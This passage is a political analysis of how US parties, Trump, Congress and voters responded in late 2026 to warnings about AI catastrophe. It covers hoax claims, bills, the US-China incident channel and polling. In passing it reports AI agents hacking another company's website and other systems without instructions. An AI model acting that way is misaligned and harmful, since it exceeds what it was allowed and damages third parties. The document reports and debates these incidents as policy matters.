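Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the call to slow down. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026).

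### Six posts and a phone call

The next day, Monday 14 September, Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology and attacked "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters report. He said his administration had stopped people in the industry, "like Dario (Anthropic!)", from doing bad things, and that Dario was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He wrote that the only guardrails AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

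In a longer post, the president asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He also wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan noted that he did not say where Xi had announced this. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned in an article that AI endangered the country's security. The minister was worried about foreign powers using AI against China, which is different from AI escaping control, but his article shows that the Chinese government did have concerns about the technology.

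Trump wrote three more posts in less than 20 minutes late that afternoon. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reproduces them. He called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised people would soon learn whom they were working for. Then he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax", which he described as the belief that robots would march into American cities and get rid of everyone. In the last post he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and hoped that "the Voters have seen the light".

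The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage in Los Angeles at a conference run by the All-In podcast. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, and "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He said that resistance to AI suited people who did not want to see it happen, and that these "could be political people" or "could also be China" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*). He may also have conceded that the technology should be developed carefully, according to a Russian news report (Life.ru, 2026, *Трамп созвонился с главой Nvidia и устроил импровизированный стендап*).

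Trump moved from the China-race argument to the hoax claim in four days. One possible reason is that the race argument worked less well once Amodei, Altman and Musk had spoken. It is more awkward to tell the people running the American side of the race that America must stay ahead, when they are asking to go slower, than to tell an unknown researcher. Calling the warnings a hoax avoids this problem by implying that they have a hidden reason for asking. Share prices may also have played a part. Technology shares fell that Monday because investors feared that companies would spend less on AI, and Trump had tied his economic record to that spending.

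### How Trump made the case

Trump did not explain in the posts why people would be able to control a system more capable than they are. He argued mainly by comparison, listing the warnings with the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and global warming. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump had also used the word "hoax" for the Epstein files and for concern about the cost of living. Supporters who think his opponents invented the Russia story can reach a verdict on AI without learning anything about it. The comparison is a very efficient party cue because it connects a new and technical subject to loyalties that are already ten years old.

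The comparison is a poor argument. The Russia investigation and the impeachments were about the conduct of Trump and his campaign. The AI warnings were about machines, and many came from people in an industry that his administration had spent 20 months promoting. Climate change is a closer match, since in both cases experts warn of a worldwide danger and the remedies would cost companies money. But scientists have measured the planet's warming for well over a century, and nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so a person could reasonably doubt the AI warning while accepting the climate one.

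He also replaced the warning with a sillier one about robots marching into cities. Coxon had written about systems that could "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources", and Amodei had written about hijacked computers. Neither had predicted marching robots, so a listener could find that idea ridiculous without learning anything about what they had said.

The president's posts blamed traitors and leakers, then Amodei, then revolutionaries with unnamed employers, then Democrats. On the telephone, the suspect was possibly China. The accusation is difficult to disprove because clearing one suspect leaves the others.

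Trump's question about bankruptcy is the oddest part. He seems to have meant that company heads who ask for ruinous regulation must have a hidden motive. But if the rules would ruin them, the simplest explanation for their asking is that they are frightened. The older charge of regulatory capture at least gave the companies a motive for asking, but that motive makes no sense if, as Trump claimed, the rules would destroy them.

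The president's claim that the danger is a hoax also seems to conflict with his offer to be the guardrail, since nobody needs to guard against a danger that doesn't exist. Charitably, he may think that takeover is a fantasy but misuse is real. This would fit his June 2026 order, under which the government can test models for hacking abilities, and his boast of having restrained Amodei. On this reading, he accepts that AI needs some control but wants it to depend on his own judgement. However, his term ends in January 2029, and a president who has already ruled out loss of control has little reason to look for signs of it.

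### Where the hoax claim came from

Trump's allies in the technology industry made a similar case before he did. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in 2025, described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts on All-In suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a campaign to manipulate what people think. Basu reported that they linked it to the election season and to the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies. Trump's call to their conference came days later.

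Basu concluded that Trump was adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies already believed. That seems right, though nobody has shown that he got the idea from the podcast. Sacks clearly had influence with Trump, whom he helped persuade in May to call off the signing of an order on testing AI models. But Trump has called unwelcome claims hoaxes for years, so he could have chosen the word himself. He also left out open-source AI, which was central to the co-hosts' explanation of what the companies stood to gain.

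Sacks's phrase has some truth in it. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have funded research groups, campaigns and policy fellowships, including the fellows' salaries that Politico reported on in 2023. Organised funding can help a warning spread, and critics are entitled to ask who provides it, but it doesn't show that the recipients are lying. The AI industry also has a political fund, and that doesn't prove its arguments about China are invented.

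### Three versions of the charge

Trump and the All-In hosts mixed together three different accusations. Each implies something that an investigator could look for.

| Version | Who is behind the alarm | What they want | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election tactic | Democrats | To defeat Republicans in November | Warnings that start with the campaign and come mainly from Democrats |
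| Company scheme | Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers | Investors' money, or protection from competitors | Warnings that raise the companies' value, and proposals that cost rivals more than themselves |
| Sabotage | China or other enemies of the United States | To stop American AI | Links between the people giving the warnings and a hostile government |

The evidence that Coxon's warning was an election tactic is mostly its timing. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterms, when data centres were already a major campaign issue, and Democrats and their allies took up the warning at once. The day after the resignation, Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

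The warnings are much older. Musk told governors in 2017 that AI was an existential risk, and Amodei, Altman and hundreds of researchers signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023, almost a year and a half before the next national election. Amodei returned to the subject in a 20,000-word essay in January 2026, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, and again in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These two essays are weaker evidence that the warnings were not an election tactic, since a long campaign could have started in January. But the January essay would have been a strange way to start one, because Amodei used it to criticise the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", although he also argued that the world was "considerably closer to real danger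 in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The people involved do not fit the theory well either. Musk is a former Trump ally who called Anthropic an enemy of Western civilisation in February. Ted Cruz had opposed AI regulation for years, but the day after Coxon's posts he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, according to Axios. The companies feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. The summer's events explain the timing at least as well, because OpenAI's models had just done something people had predicted for years. Democrats did use the warnings, but that does not mean they invented them.

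The idea of a company scheme is harder to dismiss. People had long suspected that talk of doom was salesmanship, and this became more plausible when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". A few days before Trump's call, Huang told an investors' conference, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," but he was talking about alarm over cybersecurity, which helps companies that sell protection against hackers.

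Amodei called for building powerful AI more slowly, whereas a company trying to attract investors would be expected to boast about its products and promise to build them quickly. Shares fell on the next trading day, which is bad news for a company about to list. It also doesn't help to sell shares when the head of alignment research says there is no plan, or when a company admits that its models attacked another firm's website. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and he had left the company whose product he was supposedly marketing.

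On the other hand, talking is easier than acting. When Trump wrote his posts, Anthropic had firmly committed itself only to letting in evaluators, and the rest of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments. He had even promised that progress would "still seem fast". Investors may well have lost more money from the essay than Anthropic had yet given up.

The protection theory has better evidence, some of it in the essay. Amodei wanted governments to require other leading companies to accept evaluators, which Anthropic would already have. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down by the same amount, the leaders keep their lead and can all spend less on the race. In most industries people would call such an agreement a cartel. Members of a cartel are usually rivals,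 so the bitter rivalry between Altman and Musk doesn't show that their support is sincere.

But a cartel has to keep outsiders from catching up, and this one would have trouble doing so. Chinese companies and developers of open-source models could keep working while the American leaders slowed down. If Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about open-source competition, as the All-In hosts suspected, slowing their own research would make the problem worse unless they also persuaded governments to restrict those competitors. Amodei's third step might eventually lead to such restrictions in China, but he said international agreement could be much harder to achieve. Commercial interest also does not explain why academics signed the warnings of 2023.

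Trump offered a motive for the alleged sabotage and promised that proof would come later. China would gain if the US slowed down alone, and its security minister had just complained about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But Trump did not name anyone working for a foreign government or describe any evidence. Amodei is also an unlikely agent for Beijing, because he has repeatedly asked for tighter limits on selling chips to China and presented coordinated pacing as a way to keep the American lead.

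These versions also conflict with each other. The companies cannot be both the winners from and the victims of the same rules. They are also unlikely partners for Democrats who want to stop them from building data centres. It is quite believable that frightened researchers, ambitious companies and Democrats looking for an issue each used the same warning for their own purposes. But that would not be a hoax, because a hoax requires somebody who knows that the story is false and tells it anyway. Nobody had produced a message or a witness to show that Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei privately disbelieved what they were saying.

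### The case against the warnings without a hoax

Huang came closer than Trump did to the view that the warnings are wrong but not part of a conspiracy. In Los Angeles he praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously, but he called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science". He has an obvious interest, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown and its shares fell 3.4% that day, but his argument still deserves an answer.

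Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement. There are no past cases to check it against, so another informed person could say 0.1% and nobody could point to an error. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend. For this to lead to extinction, several more things would have to happen, including AI systems becoming far more capable and developers failing to fix the fault even after seeing it. A sceptic can accept everything in Amodei's description of the incident and still expect ordinary engineering to fix the problem, as it has fixed dangerous faults in aircraft and power stations.

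The usual reply is that aircraft engineers learn from crashes, but people might not get to learn from the first failure of a superintelligent system. This is a good reason for caution even when the odds are very uncertain, but anyone deciding how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for safety still needs at least a rough estimate of those odds. Amodei himself wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

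Sceptics also ask why people who believe the warnings keep building the technology. Axios observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Huang advised that a company should slow down or stop if its own people think it is "out of control", which leaves the decision with the worried company. Amodei answered that a careful company that drops out leaves AI to authoritarian governments or loses the chance to set an example. Competition does put pressure on a company that wants to stop, but every competitor can make the same argument, so it can be used to excuse almost any speed. Coxon complained that both of his former employers were racing.

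Outsiders can do little to settle this. The leading companies work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, so they may be frightened by something real that nobody else can examine, or they may be exaggerating. Amodei's evaluators would help in either case, because people who do not work for the company could report what its unreleased models do. People who suspect Anthropic of inventing dangers have as much reason to want evaluators there as people who suspect it of hiding dangers.

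## 15 September to December 2026: how the parties responded through the midterm elections

On 15 September, the day after Trump called AI catastrophe a hoax, reporters asked Republicans in Congress whether they agreed. Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the speaker of the House, defended Trump by interpreting his claim more narrowly. Johnson said Trump only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), which summarised reporting by the news channel MS NOW. He also pointed out that the election was 49 days away.

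Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had said there was a serious chance that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson denied that this was certain, which Hubinger had not claimed, and so avoided having to say how large a risk Congress should accept. The rest of his case was that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He had told CNN much the same the day before Trump's posts, so he did not need to change his position to support the president.

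### Which Republicans followed the president

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. The bluntest was Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and so risked less by contradicting Trump. "It's not a hoax," he said. "It's a real thing." In July 2025 Tillis had been the only senator to vote for keeping the ten-year ban on state AI laws. He still wanted the industry to begin with "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could put some of the results into law.

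Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America", a judgement about voters that someone could share while thinking Trump was right. Two representatives who usually stay close to the president disagreed with him on the substance. Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier" about them.

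John Kennedy of Louisiana gave a fair summary of the fear of losing control of AI when he described "The Terminator risk", that AI systems could become something like "an independent species" and "no longer work for us". He had already asked Senate witnesses about extinction in 2023, so this was not a change of position. Earlier in September, he had blamed AI executives for the public backlash, calling them "high-IQ, stupid people" and "terrible marketers" in an interview reported by Washington Examiner's *John Kennedy knocks AI executives’ messaging failures*.

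A dozen or so is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those willing to talk to MS NOW may not have been typical. Other Republicans rejected the warnings for a different reason from Trump's. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses had often asked him for regulation because they wanted less competition. He added that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products, but he also wanted their engineers to concentrate on safety.

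These senators were alleging regulatory capture, which suited them better than the hoax claim because a senator who says that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals does not have to explain why Anthropic's models attacked another company's website. Cruz shows how easily a politician can change emphasis. He said guardrails were needed the day after Coxon's posts, but two weeks later he was stressing the companies' motives. He had not strictly contradicted himself, and in between he told reporters that his committee was "working hard" towards votes on an AI bill.

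The Senate's Republican leaders mostly talked about the timetable for legislation. John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, said he was still working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in any depth. The president had posted about AI six times the day before, so the omission suggests that many of them preferred not to argue about it.

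Conservative writers had more freedom. The historian Victor Davis Hanson wrote in American Greatness that Democrats had seized on the alarm "almost on cue" six weeks before the midterms (excerpted on the website Hot Air in Welborn, 2026, *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*). Hanson accepted that OpenAI's systems had hacked another company's computers, but he complained that Democrats were exploiting the danger. That claim is weaker than Trump's and much easier to defend.

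He also mocked the left's demand for international treaties, listing failures from the League of Nations to the Paris climate accord. His list left out the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A better objection is that an AI treaty would be harder to verify, since an inspector can detect a banned gas in the atmosphere more easily than a training run in a data centre. Trump himself was about to make a small AI agreement with China.

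### Hawley's hearing on rogue AI

Josh Hawley of Missouri held his position long before the posts and pressed it harder afterwards. He and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to make the government test advanced AI. They wrote that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs and visiting websites.

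On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on agents that hack without instructions. The day before, he announced a second bill, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He treated agents as products, saying that if one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported.

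Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing civil law might already cover such cases, but that criminal law would be awkward to apply. Hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard written for people. If nobody at the company meant the agent to break in, prosecutors may have no one to convict. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if no one shows it was careless. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies during development. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning models produce while working, so that investigators could trace what an agent did and why.

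Liability makes someone pay after harm has occurred, which suits a hacked hospital but is a poor remedy for extinction. It could still reduce extinction risk indirectly, since a company that fears ruinous lawsuits over small incidents has a reason to find out how its systems fail. Hawley's testing bill addresses loss of control more directly. He could promote both liability and testing without asking other Republicans to accept that AI might cause extinction.

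Few Republican senators joined Hawley. Scott told the hearing repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, children and the reporting of incidents. Politico thought Hawley's "populist push" was exposing a split in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). The hearing suggested that the split was real but that Hawley had little support among Republicans in the Senate.

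Outside Congress, Steve Bannon sided with Hawley. On 15 September he and Bernie Sanders both took part in the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a conference in Washington. Spokane Public Radio covered his position in *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). This wasn't a change of mind for Bannon either, since he had signed the statement against superintelligence a year earlier.

### Republican governors and candidates

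Republicans outside Washington had been moving away from Trump on AI for months, mostly over state powers and data centres. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida attacked the White House over the possibility that it would block state AI laws (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*). On 13 September he also criticised the Democrats' plans for AI oversight (Jacob B., *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight*, 2026). Both criticisms are consistent with wanting states to write the rules. Byron Donalds, the congressman Trump had endorsed to succeed DeSantis, also broke with the president over who should regulate AI, on the day in June that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI (Latin Times, *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI*, 2026).

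Governor Greg Abbott of Texas made the clearest reversal. A strong Trump supporter in a tight race for re-election, he urged the state's environmental regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centres. In an opinion column, *Trump's adamant AI stance*, Leubsdorf (2026) called the president's position another burden on his party.

In August, before anyone at Anthropic resigned, CNN (2026) reported on a Republican Party memo warning that data centres were an "anchor" on candidates. Bobic (2026), in *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*, found that many Republican candidates had pledged by early September to pause construction of new data centres. The liberal podcaster Greg Sargent argued that Trump's posts then undermined Republican efforts to seem concerned about AI (Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*). Sargent is a known critic of Trump, but the Republican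 memo also described a political risk to the party's candidates.

None of this shows that Abbott or the other candidates feared extinction. A candidate can support a pause on data centres because of noise, water or electricity bills, and local voters had complained about all three. A pause would also slow AI development if enough states adopted one, and Sanders had proposed a national freeze partly for that reason.

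### What Democrats proposed

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, presented a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Unlike Sanders's March bill on data centres, this one directly addressed the danger from superintelligence, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as setting a firm limit on one type of AI.

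A ban of this kind would be hard to enforce. Officials would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished it, but developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A regulator would probably have to stop projects well before they reached superintelligence, and companies would dispute where to set the limit.

Most of the other bills had sponsors from both parties and asked for less.

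| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders; Casar | Ban the most advanced AI; create a federal department |
| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan, Democrat; Jay Obernolte, Republican | Large developers publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk; no state laws on AI development for three years |
| Kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu, Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Powerful models need a shutdown mechanism; Homeland Security can order its use |
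| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley; Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Liability bill (announced) | Hawley | Developers pay for reckless design, users for reckless deployment |

Democratic leaders preferred the milder proposals on this list. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's bill as an example of its work on AI. The bill would require the companies it covered to publish their plans, much as they already did under the California and New York laws. Trahan said the bill "should just be the start" and would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it. Trump's June order had given the testing to the National Security Agency, which keeps its work classified.

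Some Democrats opposed her bill because it would suspend state laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she would oppose overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak, and that she wanted "independent testing and real safeguards". Democrats disagreed about preemption and about how far to go, but at Hawley's hearing they all focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews.

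Hanson's charge that Democrats made AI catastrophe their new cause therefore fits Sanders, Casar and Lieu much better than it fits Jeffries. Roll Call found in mid-September that neither party had agreed on a legislative plan. The House passed an AI bill that week, but it dealt with the electricity costs of data centres. The House then recessed until after the election.

In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (2026) argued that both parties were afraid to exploit public mistrust of AI companies. He inferred from a Politico poll that a candidate in favour of AI would lose a presidential election badly to one against it. That inference was hasty, since people who dislike AI may still vote on other issues. But he was right that party leaders made little use of an apparently popular position. He quoted one explanation, that opponents of regulation "spend huge amounts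 of money" to defeat its supporters.

### Agreements with Xi and with the companies

Trump had called the danger a hoax and said that a clever president was the only guardrail AI needed, but he agreed to two additional guardrails before the end of September.

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days, and on 26 September the US and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House described the channel as a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November.

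Such a channel could be useful when nobody knows who is responsible for an attack. If an American company's runaway agents broke into Chinese banks, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. Trump had worried in 2024 about a similar mistake, set off by a fake video. But the channel does not limit what either country can build. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

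Xi said in his opening remarks that AI must always remain "under human control". Ten days earlier, Trump had written that Xi would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Both statements can be true if Xi was describing an ideal and Trump was describing policy, but Xi did not treat loss of control as a hoax.

The second agreement was with the industry. On 29 September, soon after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. The executives signed a document calling for "layers of controls and audits" and making each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. Trump called it "morally binding", but it was not legally enforceable. Blumenthal had complained in 2023 that the companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden White House were unenforceable too. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat at Hawley's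 hearing, warned against "empty declarations".

Hawley was more generous to the administration, which he thought was already doing some of the testing in his bill "informally". He said he would "like to put a little more process around it". His remark suggests that federal policy changed less in September than Trump's language did. Trump called the danger a hoax but kept some precautions, such as tests of hacking abilities, company audits and a channel for reporting incidents. A president who fears cyberattacks would find these useful even if he thought extinction was a fantasy, so they do not show that Trump secretly believed the warnings.

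Trump would not accept international rules on AI. When he and Xi met again in November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for AI to stay under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported both positions on 19 November.

### "Super intelligence"

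During Xi's visit, the White House also announced that both countries would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Trump then signed an order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. On 29 September, the conservative website RedState covered the order in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (Clark, 2026), using the new name in the headline without quotation marks.

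On Truth Social, Trump justified renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" by calling the name "the highly accepted new and more accurate term", and in October he wrote that people who refused to use it would be "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The name is less accurate for most of what it now covers, such as spam filters, which are not superintelligent in the sense researchers use.

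Jason Blazakis, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, called the change a rebranding but thought its effects went beyond the name. He argued that Trump had entered a dispute between technologists who expect superintelligence to bring abundance and people who expect it to end in disaster. Both groups used the word, and the second used it for the thing they feared. If "super intelligence" also means every chatbot and photo editor, it is harder to say briefly what Sanders and Casar wanted to ban. A voter who hears that Democrats want to outlaw super intelligence might well think the ban would cover the assistant on a phone.

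There is no good evidence that Trump intended this. He likes superlatives, and "super" may have sounded better to him than "artificial". The threat about enemies had a more predictable effect, because it made word choice a sign of loyalty. By the president's account, a Republican who still said "AI" in October was taking a side, even though "AI" was the ordinary English term.

### Money, votes and what the result can show

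AI companies and their investors tried to influence the election through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million and support from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its main opponents were the Public First groups, founded by former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to one of these groups. Trump's allies could reasonably cite this donation as evidence of organised money behind AI safety, although the other side had much more.

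Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI and was running for the House in a Manhattan Democratic primary. An affiliate attacked him over his past work for Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. That was a better line of attack with Democratic voters than criticizing safety plans. It also made the primary a poor test of what voters thought of his AI law, since an advertisement about deportations could sway them regardless of their views on it.

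The spending could deter lawmakers it never targeted. A member of Congress who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide to avoid the subject of AI, and that decision would not show up in votes or speeches. Wilkins's explanation for both parties' silence depends on this deterrence. The explanation is plausible, but members would also stay silent if they thought voters cared more about prices.

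Republicans did badly on 3 November. Raw Story's *'Strap in': Trump's longtime ally predicts all-out GOP war after midterm wipeout* (2026) reported that Bannon told the New York Times, "We're having a civil war inside the Republican Party." He was talking about the future of Trump's movement. Bannon and the technology right disagree about AI, but they had quarrelled over immigration and much else before that.

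It is unclear from the defeat whether the hoax claim lost Republicans votes. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Republicans had to defend a war with Iran and high prices. AI was also an unusually hard issue to vote on. Where the Republican candidate had promised to pause data centres, residents angry about them could vote for either party. Hardly any voters could choose between a candidate who wanted to stop superintelligence and one who called the extinction risk a hoax.

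To detect any effect of AI on the vote, researchers would need to ask voters about AI separately from electricity bills and the economy, or compare similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI. Even voters who name AI as a reason for their choice may be thinking of jobs or power lines rather than extinction. Data centres could hurt Republicans even if concern about extinction changed no votes.

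On 30 November, four weeks after the election, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its work on making models behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

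In September Amodei had mostly asked other people to act. This time his company imposed a six-week delay on itself, while its competitors remained free to continue. The timing also counts against the view that the warnings were a Democratic election tactic, because a delay announced after the vote could not win any seats. A cynic could still call the delay an easy way to look responsible. Anthropic chose its length, and no federal law would stop the company from starting sooner.

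## What voters believed, and whether they followed their leaders

In 2023 American conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were much more likely to worry about it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% to 61%. Among conservatives the share went from 45% to 44%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

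The partisan gap, measured as the liberal figure minus the conservative one, moved 20 points, from −3 (42 − 45) in 2023 to 17 (61 − 44) in 2026. The liberal figure rose 19 points and the conservative figure fell by one.

YouGov had published the comparison by 15 September, the day after Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax, so the posts could have influenced only the last few answers, if any. Voters had already split before then. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* also found a gap in March 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried that a technology would end the human race. That question covered any technology, and YouGov grouped people by party rather than ideology, so the difference between March's nine-point gap and September's 17-point gap does not necessarily mean that the split grew.

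### Who moved, and who moved first

The flat conservative figure doesn't establish that Republican leaders had no influence on their voters before September. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became far more capable and the news about it became more alarming. This may have pushed everyone's worry up, while the party's talk of China and overregulation offset this among conservatives. Conservatives may also have ignored both the news and the party. Either explanation is consistent with their figure going from 45% to 44%.

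The change of president might also explain part of the increase in worry among liberals. Joe Biden was in office for the first survey and Trump for the second, and people often worry more about a danger when they distrust the government in charge of it. But if distrust were the only cause, conservatives would have become less worried once Trump took over, and they didn't.

It is hard to show that liberals were following Democratic leaders either. By March 2026, Bernie Sanders was warning that AI threatened the human race, but Hakeem Jeffries was still talking mostly about innovation. Liberals could have become worried because of what they read in the news, or because they disliked the technology executives around Trump.

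Data centres are a clearer case of voters moving without their leader. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 38% of Republicans opposed building new data centres in their area in February and March 2026. About four months later, the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* put the figure at 54%. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Trump supported data centres throughout, and the Republican memo calling them an "anchor" on candidates came only in August, so candidates seem to have followed voters on this issue.

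But voters can see and hear a data centre, and blame it for their electricity bills. To judge extinction risk, they rely much more on people they trust, so party leaders might influence them more.

Republicans were also growing more positive about AI in general while their worry about extinction stayed flat. These trends are compatible, because someone can like today's chatbots and still fear what more advanced AI might do. In May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats (Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026)).

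### The first polls after the hoax posts

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of four points. It does not name a pollster. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, probably ran the survey, because AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from June, has the same sample size and almost the same layout and description of methods.

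Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Most of the others were unsure about his AI policy (42%), and 18% disapproved of it, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of his job performance overall. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his AI policy and only 10% were unsure. Some Democrats probably knew little about the policy and answered according to what they thought of Trump.

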